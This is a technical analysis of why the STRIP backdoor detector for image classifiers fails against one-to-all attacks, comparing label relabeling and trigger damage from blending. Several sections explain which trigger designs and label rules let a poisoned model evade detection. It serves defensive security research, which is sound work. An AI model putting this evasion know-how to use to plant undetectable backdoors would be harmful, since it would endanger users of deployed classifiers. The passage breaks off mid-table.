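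In their own demonstration with the handwritten 8, the labels change from blend to blend, which is the behavior the second score captures. Several later descriptions of STRIP also suggest this score. *Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations* describes the entropy as a measure of how random the predicted labels are across all the blends. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, write that STRIP treats an input as poisoned if the predictions are consistent. A programmer working from either description could reasonably pool the predictions, or count the labels and take the entropy of the counts. Different papers may therefore report STRIP results based on different scores.

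For the attacks that STRIP was designed to detect, the choice of score makes little difference for poisoned inputs. If the trigger forces the same confident label in every blend, both scores are close to zero. The published formula works on clean inputs because a network's predictions are usually uncertain when a picture shows two objects at once. On CIFAR-10, the typical uncertainty was nearly one bit, close to that of an even choice between two classes.

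The uncertainty was much smaller on MNIST, where the entropy of 0.196 bits is about that of a prediction of 97% for one digit and 3% for another. The network apparently gave one digit a high probability on most blends of clean digits, but that digit varied from blend to blend, and the published score doesn't measure this variation. This may partly explain why STRIP did worst on MNIST, the easiest data set. Pooling the predictions would have raised the scores of clean digits and left those of most poisoned digits near zero.

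### The single-label assumption and the dispute over scope

STRIP needs a poisoned input to produce the same label in nearly all of its blends. In symbols, there must be one class c such that

f(α·T(x) + β·cₙ) = c for almost every clean image cₙ

and the model must be confident of it. Two things have to hold for this. The trigger has to go on activating the backdoor after blending, a condition called trigger survival. And once activated, the backdoor has to give a label that doesn't depend on what else is in the blend. An all-to-one label rule guarantees the second condition. The rule of a one-to-all attack, which Gu and colleagues call all-to-all, does not, because the label depends on the class that the network recognizes, and a blend contains parts of two pictures.

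The literature states STRIP's assumption in several ways that are easy to confuse. Li, Li and colleagues say that STRIP relies on "sample-agnostic" triggers, meaning that every poisoned picture carries the same pattern. A white square that makes the classifier label every digit as the next one satisfies that condition, since the square is always the same and only the label varies. *Deep Learning Backdoors*, a survey chapter by Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), discusses defenses that rely on the backdoor acting on pictures of every class. The white-square backdoor does this too, but it violates STRIP's narrower requirement of a single attacker-chosen label.

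Gao and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might evade STRIP with a class-specific trigger, which works only on pictures from certain classes, and they compare this strategy to the all-to-all attack of Gu and colleagues. They place such triggers outside their threat model for two reasons. First, an attacker who only wants to change the label of particular inputs could use adversarial examples instead, which is easier because it requires no tampering with the model or its training data. Second, a class-specific trigger is harder to plant in some settings. In federated learning, for example, many participants train a model together and each controls only its own data, so an attacker may have no access to pictures of the other classes.

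Both reasons apply better to class-specific triggers than to an attack that gives every class its own wrong label. An adversarial example usually has to be computed for each picture, but this attack's trigger is a fixed mark that the attacker can print once and put on anything. The attack also isn't limited to particular inputs, since it changes the label of pictures from every class. The attacker gives up the freedom to pick the wrong label, but that may not matter to someone who only wants a car to misread its signs. The argument from federated learning is sound, but it concerns an attacker with partial access to the data. Gao and colleagues begin from a customer who hands the whole training process to an outside company. In that situation, an attacker needs no extra access to give each class a different wrong label, because the trigger and the pictures stay the same and only the assigned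 labels change.

In *NNoculation*, Veldanda, Liu and colleagues (2021) list STRIP among the defenses that assume a single target label and argue that an attacker can easily get around such assumptions. Two of them, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, were among the three researchers who introduced the attack in *BadNets* under the name "all-to-all". In both papers' threat models, the attacker controls training.

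They also tested the claim by planting a backdoor in an MNIST classifier with the architecture that Gao and colleagues had used. The trigger was meant to turn each digit into the next one up, and it worked on 95.91% of triggered digits. At a false rejection rate of 5%, STRIP let through 98.39% of the poisoned inputs, so it flagged poisoned digits less often than clean ones and did worse than flagging 5% of all pictures at random. The customer would be better off without STRIP, because it would reduce the attack's success rate only from 95.9% to about 94.4%, while reducing the share of clean digits that the system accepts and classifies correctly from 97.8% to about 92.9%.

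This result differs greatly from the 1.85% that Gao and colleagues measured on MNIST. Both experiments used the same architecture, so that can't explain the difference, but the trigger and training settings changed along with the label rule. A constant label is evidently not enough for STRIP to work, either. In the same comparison, Veldanda and colleagues tested German traffic signs using a sticky-note trigger whose position varied and a single attacker-chosen label, and STRIP missed 90.28% of the poisoned inputs.

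Gao and colleagues' threat model is a legitimate description of what they tested, and they stated its limit. But a defender cannot tell whether a given model falls within that threat model. The attacker, who knows how STRIP works, chooses the label rule, and the defender can't learn that rule from clean pictures. When STRIP accepts a picture, the defender can conclude at most that the picture doesn't carry a trigger that forces one label and survives blending.

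## The first explanation: the prediction still depends on the image

STRIP treats steady predictions across blends as the sign of a trigger. A one-to-all backdoor's predictions aren't steady, because the target label changes whenever blending changes the class the network recognizes. If this explanation is right, STRIP fails even when the trigger works in every blend.

Gao and colleagues come close to this view when they limit STRIP to "input-agnostic" triggers, which send any image to one target class. Veldanda and colleagues are more explicit and blame STRIP's failure on its reliance on a single target label.

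Wang and colleagues describe this mechanism, in which a backdoor with several labels must first recognize the original class. They use it to explain why the Fine-Pruning defense fails. Fine-Pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean pictures, in the hope that these neurons serve only the backdoor. Wang and colleagues did not test STRIP, but their explanation seems to apply there too, because blending disturbs the recognition on which the label depends.

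Fu and colleagues also note that the attack depends on both the trigger and the picture's benign features, but they blame STRIP's failure on blending, which they think breaks the trigger. Tang and colleagues reached a similar view by studying their own backdoor, which works only on pictures of one class. They argue that STRIP works only if the trigger dominates the network's representation of a picture, meaning the internal numbers from which the network computes the label. When the label also depends on features of the benign class, the trigger no longer dominates, and laying a second picture over the first weakens those features.

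### Renaming the labels leaves the entropy unchanged

An exact version of the claim follows from the definitions of the label rule and of entropy. Take a picture without the trigger, blend it with a clean image, and let pᵢ be the probability that the model gives to class i. Now add the trigger to the picture and make the same blend again. Suppose that the backdoor is active and treats the blend as it treats a whole picture, so that it moves the probability of each class i to the label η(i). The new probability of label j is then

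qⱼ = Σ pᵢ, summed over all classes i with η(i) = j

Under a one-to-all rule, exactly one class maps to each label, so q contains the same numbers as p in a different order. Entropy does not depend on the order, and therefore H(q) = H(p).

With three classes and p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), shifting each class to the next gives q = (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). Both have an entropy of 1.49 bits. A constant label rule puts all the probability on one label, for example q = (1, 0, 0), so the entropy is zero.

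The result holds for both ways of scoring a picture from its N blends. STRIP's published formula averages the entropies of the separate predictions, and since none of these entropies changes, neither does their average. Li and colleagues, in their work on sample-specific triggers, instead describe the score as the entropy of the average prediction. Write P for the reordering of the probabilities. Then

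H([P p₁ + ... + P p_N] / N) = H(P [p₁ + ... + p_N] / N) = H([p₁ + ... + p_N] / N)

where p₁ to p_N are now the full lists of probabilities for the N blends. The first step works because the model has only one label rule and so applies the same reordering to every blend. The second step again uses the fact that entropy ignores the order.

A third version of the score would count how often the model predicts each label. Gao and colleagues illustrate STRIP with bar charts of these counts for digits over 1,000 blends. A one-to-all rule moves the bars to other digits without changing their heights, so this score is also the same with and without the trigger.

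If every picture scores the same with the trigger as without it, the scores of poisoned and clean inputs have the same distribution. The AUROC is then 0.5, and STRIP flags poisoned and clean inputs at the same rate. At a false rejection rate of 5%, it lets through 95% of the poisoned inputs. Veldanda and colleagues found that 98.39% got through at that setting, and Fu and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.457. Both results are slightly worse for the defender than the derived values.

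More blends or a better threshold would not help, because there is no difference between the two groups to detect. Any other score that ignores which label is which would fail for the same reason. A detector that used the labels of the clean images, which STRIP ignores, could flag that the model had predicted 4 for a blend with a 3, and the derivation doesn't rule out that such a detector would work.

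The attacker gets this protection without extra training. Gao and colleagues tried a more laborious way to hide a backdoor from STRIP. For each of 600 poisoned training images, they added ten blends with random labels to teach the network to give random predictions on blends of pictures with the trigger. The attack still succeeded on 99.95% of poisoned inputs, and clean and poisoned inputs had similar entropies. But the entropy of clean pictures rose above 3 bits, close to the maximum for ten classes, and no longer followed a normal distribution. A defender could notice this from clean pictures alone. A one-to-all attacker doesn't train on blends, so there is no obvious reason for the entropy of clean pictures to look unusual.

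### One digit in four blends

The table below uses invented probabilities to show how the label rule affects the result when the handwritten 8 from Gao and colleagues' demonstration is blended with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7. The rule with two labels turns the digits 0 to 4 into 6 and the digits 5 to 9 into 1. Each cell gives the predicted label, followed by the entropy of the prediction in bits.

| Second digit | Probabilities without the trigger | No trigger | One-to-all | Two labels | All-to-one |
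|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 for 8, 0.3 for 5, 0.2 for 3 | 8 (1.49) | 9 (1.49) | 1 (0.72) | 7 (0) |
| 3 | 0.6 for 3, 0.4 for 8 | 3 (0.97) | 4 (0.97) | 6 (0.97) | 7 (0) |
| 0 | 0.7 for 0, 0.3 for 8 | 0 (0.88) | 1 (0.88) | 6 (0.88) | 7 (0) |
| 7 | 0.5 for 7, 0.3 for 8, 0.2 for 9 | 7 (1.49) | 8 (1.49) | 1 (0) | 7 (0) |
| Average of the entropies | | 1.21 | 1.21 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Entropy of the average | | 2.31 | 2.31 | 0.95 | 0 |

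The trigger is fully active in all four blends of the one-to-all column, yet the labels are 9, 4, 1 and 8, which vary exactly as much as the labels of the clean picture do. Changing labels are therefore poor evidence that blending has damaged a one-to-all trigger. The unblended 8 with the trigger is labeled 9 and three of the four blends are not, so someone who saw only these outputs might wrongly conclude that the trigger had stopped working.

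### When several classes share a label

Other rules fall between the two extremes, with several labels that classes share. Merging classes can lower the entropy but never raise it. If the first two classes in the three-class example share a label, p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) becomes (0.8, 0.2), and the entropy falls from 1.49 to 0.72 bits. The difference is the model's uncertainty between the first two classes, which no longer affects the label. Merging either of the other pairs lowers the entropy less, to 0.88 bits for the first and third classes and 1 bit for the second and third.

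A rough calculation shows how many labels an attacker would need. On CIFAR-10 with a small trigger, Gao and colleagues measured a mean entropy of 0.97 bits for clean pictures, and their threshold for a 1% false rejection rate was 0.28. The calculation assumes that a blend has zero entropy if the classes of its two pictures lead to the same label, and that merging classes under one label does not change the entropy of other blends. Nine out of ten randomly drawn images belong to a different class from the test picture, so blends of two different classes must average 0.97 / 0.9 ≈ 1.08 bits. If the attacker divides the ten classes into X equal groups, each with its own label, a fraction 1 − 1/X of the drawn images belong to a different group from the test picture.

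| Number of attacker-chosen labels | Expected mean entropy of poisoned inputs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits |
| 2 | 0.54 bits |
| 5 | 0.86 bits |
| 10 | 0.97 bits |

With two labels, the typical poisoned input would score almost twice the threshold. This estimate is probably somewhat high, because merging also removes some uncertainty from blends of pictures in different groups. Still, an attacker would not need a full one-to-all rule to get many poisoned inputs past STRIP. Wang and colleagues planted backdoors with two, five, eight and ten labels on CIFAR-10. Running STRIP on these would be a good test of the prediction, but the study used other defenses.

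The same reasoning applies to backdoors that have a single attacker-chosen label but work only on some classes. Gao and colleagues planted one on CIFAR-10 that turned seven classes, from airplane to frog, into horse and was meant to leave the predictions for ships and trucks unchanged. With the trigger, eight of the ten classes are therefore classified as horse, and only blends with a ship or a truck should keep their uncertainty. On the assumptions above, this gives a mean entropy of about 0.22 bits, below the threshold of 0.28. Gao and colleagues did find clearly different entropy distributions for clean and poisoned inputs, and they suggest that inputs with extremely low entropy are more likely to carry the trigger. But they rate STRIP as ineffective against such backdoors because they think a defender would need some poisoned inputs to use this difference.

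Tang and colleagues' backdoor on German traffic signs applied to only one of the 43 classes. When the trigger is present, the model gives images of that class the target label and classifies images of all other classes as usual. Giving two of 43 classes the same label hardly changes the entropy of a typical blend, so STRIP should do badly. They found that the entropies of clean and poisoned inputs overlapped too much to tell the two apart.

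Both backdoors have a single target label, so the number of target labels doesn't explain why STRIP did so much worse against one than the other. The share of classes that the trigger sends to the same label is a better guide. But the comparison is rough, because the two teams used different data sets, and Tang and colleagues found clearer differences on CIFAR-10 than on traffic signs.

### What the derivation takes for granted

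The equality H(q) = H(p) holds exactly if the network behaves like a classifier followed by an optional label shift, but a real network may not. One assumption is that the backdoor acts on blends as it does on whole pictures. Ordinary poisoning adds no blends to the training data, so training doesn't determine how the network will classify an image with a trigger and two half-visible objects.

The best support for this assumption comes from Nguyen and Tran's smoothing test, in which the success rate of a one-to-all attack fell almost exactly in step with clean accuracy as the pictures became blurrier. This suggests the relabeling still works on degraded pictures as long as the network recognizes the object. The result may not extend to blends, though, because a blend contains two objects rather than one.

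Tang and colleagues obtained a less favorable result when they gave STRIP an artificial advantage. They blended each test picture only with images from the class on which their trigger worked. Both pictures in a poisoned blend then came from that class, so if the backdoor worked on blends as it does on whole pictures, the network should have confidently predicted the target label every time. Its predictions for blends of clean inputs from the other 42 classes should have remained uncertain. STRIP improved, but to catch 95% of the poisoned inputs it still had to flag 54.2% of the clean ones. Tang and colleagues think that overlapping the two pictures destroyed some of the features the network uses to recognize the class. Their backdoor may be unusually sensitive to this, because they had trained the network to ignore the trigger on pictures of other classes.

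If the trigger fails completely in some blends, that has little effect on STRIP's published score, because those blends then have the same entropy as clean ones.

The derivation also requires the model to be equally confident with and without the trigger. Suppose the model gives a blend probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 without the trigger, but is less confident with it and gives the corresponding labels 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. The entropy rises from 1.49 to 1.56 bits, so the poisoned input looks slightly less suspicious than the clean one. If the trigger instead makes the model more confident, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy falls to 1.16 bits, a difference that STRIP could detect.

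Wang and colleagues' training curves suggest lower confidence on poisoned images, because their network with ten attacker-chosen labels fitted these images less well than clean ones. The curves cover only whole images and the first rounds of training, so they don't settle how confident the network is on blends. If the difference carries over to blends, poisoned images are harder for STRIP to detect. A score based on label counts would be less affected, because it depends only on which label the network ranks first.

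### Several triggers with one label each

If this explanation is right, STRIP should also work on models with many attacker-chosen labels when each label has its own trigger, because each trigger then always produces the same label. Gao and colleagues planted ten triggers in one CIFAR-10 network, each with its own target class, so the network had as many target labels as a one-to-all backdoor. All ten triggers succeeded on every picture. At a false rejection rate of 0.5%, STRIP missed at most 0.1% of the poisoned inputs for any of them.

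Veldanda and colleagues made a closer comparison using face photographs. They planted the same three triggers in two networks. In one network, all three triggers caused inputs to be classified as the same person, and in the other, each trigger had a different target person. The table shows the share of poisoned inputs that STRIP let through at a false rejection rate of 5%.

| Trigger | One shared label | Three separate labels |
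|---|---|---|
| Lipstick | 11% | 14.1% |
| Eyebrow highlighter | 53.7% | 44.3% |
| Sunglasses | 4.9% | 3% |

Separate labels made little difference, as the explanation predicts, but the choice of trigger mattered a lot. STRIP missed about half of the pictures with the eyebrow trigger, and the label rule can't explain why. That trigger gives a constant label in both networks, so by the derivation its blends should have zero entropy.

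## The second explanation: blending damages the trigger

The blending itself may have raised the entropy of the pictures with Veldanda and colleagues' eyebrow trigger. Laying a second face over the first may have changed the highlighted eyebrows so much that they no longer activated the backdoor.

Fu and colleagues explain STRIP's failure against one-to-all attacks by saying that blending can stop many triggers from working. Once the trigger stops working, the network treats the blend like any blend of two clean pictures, and the entropy is as high as for a clean input. They don't report how often the trigger still works in a blend. In the same passage, they say the most important reason the methods they compared did badly was that the set of clean images was small.

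If blending causes the failure, STRIP should also miss all-to-one attacks whose triggers are easy to damage, and it should do better when the trigger is stronger or the blend is gentler. If the cause is instead a shortage of clean images, STRIP should do badly against every attack tested with the same few images, and adding more should help.

One-to-all attacks are a poor test of the first claim, because the input's entropy is about the same whether or not its trigger survives the blend. The useful evidence comes from attacks with a single target label, where the entropy falls close to zero only if the trigger survives.

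### One trigger pixel in a blend

If a trigger pixel with brightness 240 replaces an original pixel with brightness 40, it raises the brightness at that spot by 200 levels. The table shows how much of this difference remains after blending.

| Weights | Pixel in the clean image | Blend with the trigger | Blend without the trigger | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 20 (dark) | 130 | 30 | 100 |
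| 0.5 and 0.5 | 240 (bright) | 240 | 140 | 100 |
| 1 and 1 | 20 (dark) | 255 | 60 | 195 |
| 1 and 1 | 240 (bright) | 255 | 255 | 0 |

Equal weights of 0.5 halve the difference whatever the clean image contains, because the clean pixel adds the same amount in both cases. With t for the trigger pixel, x for the original pixel and c for the clean one,

(α·t + β·c) − (α·x + β·c) = α·(t − x)

This no longer holds when both weights are 1, because the sum cannot exceed 255. The trigger pixel stays white, but a bright clean image turns its surroundings white too. In the example, the difference between the trigger pixel and its surroundings disappears once the clean pixel reaches a brightness of 215. *MISA* (Kiourti, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a weakness of STRIP, because adding a clean image with white pixels at the trigger's position cancels the trigger, and the entropies of clean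 and poisoned inputs then overlap.

An equal-weight blend can also hide a trigger by changing the contrast between neighboring pixels, which a network partly relies on to recognize a pattern. Suppose a trigger pixel of 240 sits next to a pixel of 40, and the clean image has 40 and 240 in the same two places. Both pixels of the blend are 140, and the edge between them is gone. A clean image will rarely contain the exact negative of a trigger, but a busy one can weaken some of the trigger's edges and add edges of its own.

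Whether the trigger still works at half contrast depends on the network. A neuron might add up the evidence for the trigger, subtract a fixed amount, and pass on the result only if it is positive. If the full trigger provides evidence of 10 and the neuron subtracts 4, the output is 6. At half contrast, the evidence is 5 and the output is 1. A neuron that subtracts 6 outputs 4 for the full trigger and 0 at half contrast. Ordinary poisoning includes no half-contrast copies of the trigger, so nothing in training favors the first neuron over the second.

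This arithmetic makes the explanation less convincing for Fu and colleagues' example attack. If they put the trigger where Gu and colleagues did, in a corner that is dark in every clean digit, no clean digit could hide it or break up its edges. Only the dimming in an equal-weight blend could damage it.

### Faint triggers and triggers over the object

Dimming should matter most for triggers that are already faint. *Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations* attributes STRIP's poor results on two of three data sets to dimming. Each of the three attacks had a single target label, and they succeeded on 97.89% to 99.77% of pictures before any blending.

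| Data set | Trigger intensity | Poisoned inputs that STRIP caught | Clean inputs that STRIP flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 96.32% | 10.43% |
| GTSRB | 0.2 | 73.95% | 11.20% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.15 | 63.40% | 32.60% |

STRIP caught fewer poisoned inputs when the trigger was fainter. On Fashion-MNIST it also flagged almost a third of the clean pictures, so a threshold that flagged fewer of them would have missed even more attacks. If the intensity is a fraction of full brightness, the Fashion-MNIST trigger is about 38 brightness levels, and an equal-weight blend reduces it to about 19.

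The damage explanation predicts the order of the three results, but the intensity wasn't the only thing that changed. Each data set had a different type of network, and the trigger on Fashion-MNIST was four thin bars in the corners, whereas the other two were small squares. The comparison also doesn't count the blends in which the trigger still worked. Since the paper proposes a rival detector, its authors had less reason than STRIP's inventors to look for the blend weights that suit STRIP best.

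The trigger's position may also matter. In the survey chapter *Deep Learning Backdoors*, Li and colleagues write that STRIP works if the trigger lies in a corner or at least doesn't overlap much with the picture's main content. Otherwise, they argue, blending changes the trigger's texture and detection fails. They don't test this with an experiment, but it agrees with the pixel arithmetic, since clean digits have bright strokes in the middle and none in the corners. It also fits Fu and colleagues' comparison, where STRIP did worse against a single pixel in the center of a digit than against four pixels in the corners, though four pixels are also a stronger trigger than one.

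### Warps, filters and facial expressions

Some triggers change the whole image. WaNet warps it slightly, and a photographic filter shifts its colors. When STRIP blends in an unaltered image, the result mixes warped and unwarped edges, or shifted and unshifted colors, so the trigger no longer covers the whole image. STRIP did about as badly as guessing, or worse, against the warps and the filter that Fu and colleagues tested, even though each of these attacks had a single target label.

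Fu and colleagues also have some direct evidence that a warp is fragile. They added random noise to German traffic signs and recorded how often the network kept its original label. As the noise grew stronger, this share fell for clean signs, but for warped signs it fell at first and then rose again. Weak and medium noise separated the two groups, which they attribute to the noise breaking the trigger while leaving the benign features intact. Adding noise is different from blending in a second image, but a trigger that fails under mild noise probably won't survive a blend either.

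Two other groups ran STRIP on triggers of this kind. In *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2021) first used a small patch that makes a CIFAR-10 network output "bird". At a false rejection rate of 10%, STRIP caught 81.70% of the poisoned inputs when the backdoor came from poisoned training data, and 89.25% when it came from overwriting a narrow part of a trained network.

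The share fell heavily against blended patterns, physical objects and an Instagram filter, but Qi and colleagues give no figures. The filter is also a doubtful case, because their method had trouble planting it, so the trigger may fail even without blending. On ImageNet, the attack succeeded on 92.36% of pictures when the attacker accepted a loss of ten percentage points in clean accuracy, but on only 17.97% when the loss was limited to about three points.

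*FaceHack* (Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos, 2020) used changes to a face as triggers. Some were photo-app filters that make a face look older, younger, made up or smiling, and others were natural expressions, such as a smile or arched eyebrows. At a false rejection rate of 1%, STRIP caught none of the filtered faces and at most 30% of those with a natural expression. The filter result is ambiguous because the filters were triggers only in photographs of one person, and such a narrow label rule can defeat STRIP by itself. The natural expressions led to the same label for everyone, so they are better evidence that blending damages the trigger. Blending a smiling face with an unsmiling one puts their mouths in nearly the same place, which can obscure the smile.

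Li and colleagues used an invisible trigger that differs from picture to picture. On ImageNet and a large collection of celebrity photographs, their attack also produced higher entropies under STRIP than older attacks did. But they compared the attacks with one another and not with a detection threshold, so STRIP may still catch many pictures with this trigger.

Riaz and Yu (2026), in *Low-ASR Backdoors*, observed the link between fragile triggers and high entropy more directly. They weakened ordinary all-to-one backdoors by further training, then perturbed the pictures more and more strongly. The original triggers kept working, but the weakened ones soon failed, and the low entropy that STRIP looks for disappeared. This confirms that STRIP needs a robust trigger. It doesn't show that blending breaks a trigger that works reliably on whole pictures, because the weakened triggers seldom worked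 on whole pictures either.

### Transparent and large triggers that survive

Gao and colleagues tested faintness more cleanly. They used the same small trigger on CIFAR-10, made it increasingly transparent, and trained a backdoored network for each level of transparency. The false rejection rate was 0.5%.

| Transparency of the trigger | Attack success rate | Highest entropy of a poisoned picture | Threshold | False acceptance rate |
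|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | below 0.00001 bits | 0.100 | 0% |
| 60% | 100% | practically 0 | 0.146 | 0% |
| 70% | 100% | 0.017 bits | 0.155 | 0% |
| 80% | 100% | 0.017 bits | 0.153 | 0% |
| 90% | 99.93% | 0.622 bits | 0.225 | 0.10% |

A trigger that is 90% transparent changes a pixel by at most about 26 levels, and an equal-weight blend would reduce that to 13. That is less than the 19 levels left of the Fashion-MNIST trigger, yet STRIP missed only one in a thousand pictures poisoned with the transparent trigger. Low contrast alone evidently doesn't stop a trigger from working. A network that has learned a faint trigger can apparently recognize an even fainter version of it.

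The highest entropy rises with transparency, as the damage explanation predicts. At 90% transparency, at least one poisoned picture scored far above the threshold, so the trigger can't have dominated all of that picture's blends. But almost none of the poisoned pictures scored that high.

Gao and colleagues don't state their blend weights, which weakens this result. If both weights were 1, the trigger would have kept its full contrast wherever the summed pixel values stayed below 255. Their blends may therefore have damaged the trigger less than those of the groups that found STRIP less effective.

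They also tested a trigger that covers the whole picture, an image of the cartoon character Hello Kitty laid over each CIFAR-10 photograph at 70% transparency. The attack succeeded on 99.98% of pictures. The highest entropy of any poisoned picture was 0.0024 bits and the lowest of any clean one was 0.0035, so a threshold between the two makes no errors. The gap is narrow, but a defender who accepts a few false alarms can set the threshold well above 0.0035 bits and still catch every poisoned picture.

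This contradicts the view that STRIP fails whenever the trigger overlaps the object. A large trigger that overlaps the object may survive blending because a clean image that hides one part of it leaves other parts visible. A single-pixel trigger in the center of a digit has no other parts to remain visible.

Qi and colleagues also used Hello Kitty as a blended trigger, and they report a heavy drop in detection for blended triggers. Their trigger had a weight of 20% in the picture, while 70% transparency corresponds to a weight of 30%. This modest difference in strength seems unlikely to explain such different results by itself, given how well STRIP did against the small trigger at 90% transparency. The networks, the way of planting the backdoor and possibly the blend weights also differed. A trigger's appearance isn't enough to predict whether it will survive blending. Testing this requires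 blending the poisoned pictures and counting how often the network still gives the attacker-chosen label.

### The small set of clean images

Fu and colleagues also claim that a shortage of data hurt the methods they compared, which they gave only 130 clean images. Neural Cleanse and one other method have to fine-tune a network, which takes far more images. A third fits a statistical model to the outputs of an inner layer, which may be 100 numbers for each image, so 130 images are too few to fit it well. Fu and colleagues explain how the shortage affected each of these three methods, but they attribute STRIP's failure to the blend. Their general claim about data is therefore weak evidence that the shortage hurt STRIP.

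STRIP uses clean images to blend with each picture and to set its threshold. About ten per picture were enough for blending in Gao and colleagues' tests on traffic signs.

The threshold is more sensitive because Fu and colleagues set it so that STRIP flagged 5% of the clean images, which is only six or seven out of 130. By chance alone, the false rejection rate on new images would typically differ from 5% by about two percentage points. An error of that size can't make a good detector useless, and it doesn't affect the AUROC.

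STRIP also did well against several all-to-one attacks on MNIST with equally few clean images, so the shortage can't be the main reason it failed against the one-to-all attack on the same digits. Running STRIP on that network with a few thousand clean images would settle whether the shortage mattered. Fu and colleagues varied the number of clean images only for their own detector, which gained little from having more than 30.

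## What the experiments say about the two explanations

Relabeling and trigger damage both predict that STRIP will do about as badly as guessing against a one-to-all attack, so its failure alone isn't evidence for one explanation over the other.

The two explanations predict different results. If blending damages the trigger, STRIP should catch the attack when the trigger is sturdier or the blend is gentler. If the label rule causes the failure, STRIP should still fail even when the trigger works in every blend. For attacks with a single target label, trigger damage should still hurt STRIP, but the label rule should play no part.

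### Fifteen backdoors and one detector

Fu and colleagues ran STRIP on 15 backdoors, six of them on MNIST. For each of the six, they put the trigger on 15% of the training images of every digit. They gave STRIP 130 clean images to work with and tested it on 10,000 clean digits and the same digits with the trigger added. Five of these six backdoors always produced the label 0, and the sixth produced the next digit up.

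| Trigger on MNIST | Label | Attack success rate | AUROC of STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pixels, in the center and the upper left corner | 0 | 94.71% | 0.959 |
| Four pixels, one in each corner | 0 | 99.15% | 0.937 |
| Background pattern | 0 | 100% | 0.914 |
| Pattern blended into the whole image | 0 | 99.55% | 0.910 |
| One pixel in the center | 0 | 92.21% | 0.782 |
| Small pixel pattern | next digit up | 95.17% | 0.457 |

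Among the single-label attacks, STRIP did worst against the single central pixel. This trigger failed on about 8% of the digits even before blending. If those digits score like clean ones, a detector that caught all the others would still reach an AUROC of about 0.96, so the failures explain only a small part of the shortfall. Blending plausibly accounts for the rest by damaging the trigger, because many clean digits have a bright stroke in the center that can hide the pixel.

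The result for the two-pixel trigger supports this. This trigger also includes a central pixel, but its other pixel lies in a corner, where clean digits are dark. The AUROC was 0.959 with the corner pixel and 0.782 without it. The network may have learned to rely mainly on the corner pixel, which no clean digit can cover.

STRIP also did reasonably well against most of the single-label backdoors on other data sets. One CIFAR-10 trigger consisted of two shapes that both had to be present. Blending could disable this backdoor by damaging just one of them, yet STRIP's AUROC was 0.967, the highest in the study. Its AUROC was 0.875 against an invisible trigger computed separately for each ImageNet picture. In all, it had an AUROC of at least 0.782 against 11 of the 14 single-label backdoors.

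The exceptions were a photographic filter on German traffic signs (0.402) and the warping attack WaNet on traffic signs (0.424) and CIFAR-10 (0.510). The table below sorts the pixel triggers and the warps by label rule and by how well the trigger probably survives blending. The survival judgments are based on the type of trigger, because Fu and colleagues didn't count how often any trigger survived.

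| | Trigger that probably survives | Trigger that blending probably damages |
|---|---|---|
| One label for all classes | 0.937 and 0.959 (pixels, MNIST) | 0.510 (warp, CIFAR-10) and 0.424 (warp, GTSRB) |
| A different label for each class | 0.457 (pixel pattern, MNIST) | no result in this study |

Damage alone seems enough to defeat STRIP, since the warps defeat it with a target label that never changes. A one-to-all rule also seems to be enough, since STRIP detected other small pixel triggers well on the same MNIST digits. Damage could explain the one-to-all result only if blending damaged that trigger far more than the central pixel. That is hard to believe if the trigger was a pixel pattern in a dark corner, as it was in the original one-to-all attack on MNIST.

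### What differed besides the label rule

The MNIST comparison is not a fully controlled experiment. The one-to-all attack used a pixel pattern that none of the single-label attacks used. Its network also seems to be older than some of the others. *Detecting Backdoors in Neural Networks Using Novel Feature-Based Anomaly Detection* (Fu, Veldanda and colleagues, 2020) describes an MNIST network with the same label rule, clean accuracy (97.24%) and attack success rate (95.17%), while the corner and center triggers first appear in the 2023 paper. If the team reused the older network, its training settings may have differed from those of the newer ones.

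Each result also comes from a single trained network. Networks trained on the same data can differ because training starts from random weights, and one network per attack doesn't show by how much. The variation would have to be very large to turn 0.94 into 0.46, but it could easily account for smaller differences.

The warps and the pixel triggers were also tested on different data sets and networks. Fu and colleagues did not test a warp on MNIST, or a one-to-all attack on CIFAR-10 or traffic signs. The top row of the two-by-two table therefore compares digits with color images, and STRIP's scores could differ between them for reasons unrelated to damage.

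Veldanda and colleagues found that STRIP missed 98.39% of one-to-all inputs on MNIST, even though they had 4,500 clean images (450 of each digit), about 35 times as many as Fu and colleagues gave STRIP. A shortage of clean images is therefore not a good explanation of the failure, which removes one of these doubts. They also used a different network, with a clean accuracy of 97.76%. But three researchers worked on both papers, so the two results are less independent than results from separate laboratories would be.

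Veldanda and colleagues also tested a traffic-sign backdoor that used a filter as its trigger and always led to the same label. STRIP missed 98.34% of the filtered inputs, almost exactly the same share as for the one-to-all attack, so the miss rate alone is weak evidence about why STRIP fails.

### Worse than guessing

An AUROC of 0.457 is lower than the 0.5 expected under the simplest form of either explanation. If the network relabels every blend in full, or if the trigger fails in every blend, clean and poisoned inputs have the same entropy distribution. With 10,000 images in each group, chance would typically move the AUROC by only about 0.004. This network therefore produced somewhat higher entropies for the poisoned digits than for the clean ones, although another network trained in the same way might not.

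A trigger that survives only in part could produce such a result. Suppose that the model gives a blend the probabilities p = (0.9, 0.1, 0) without the trigger. Under a rule that moves each class to the next, a fully active trigger gives Pp = (0, 0.9, 0.1). If blending weakens the trigger, the prediction might fall between the two:

q = (1 − λ)·p + λ·Pp

Here λ is the trigger's remaining strength, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (full effect). At λ = 0.5, the prediction is (0.45, 0.5, 0.05). The probability is now split almost evenly between the class the model recognizes and the label the rule assigns to that class, and the entropy has risen from 0.47 to 1.23 bits.

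The next table gives the entropy for other strengths. For comparison, it includes an all-to-one attack in which a fully active trigger puts all the probability on the third class.

| Trigger strength λ | Entropy, one-to-all | Entropy, all-to-one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 0.25 | 1.04 bits | 1.16 bits |
| 0.5 | 1.23 bits | 1.23 bits |
| 0.75 | 1.12 bits | 0.93 bits |
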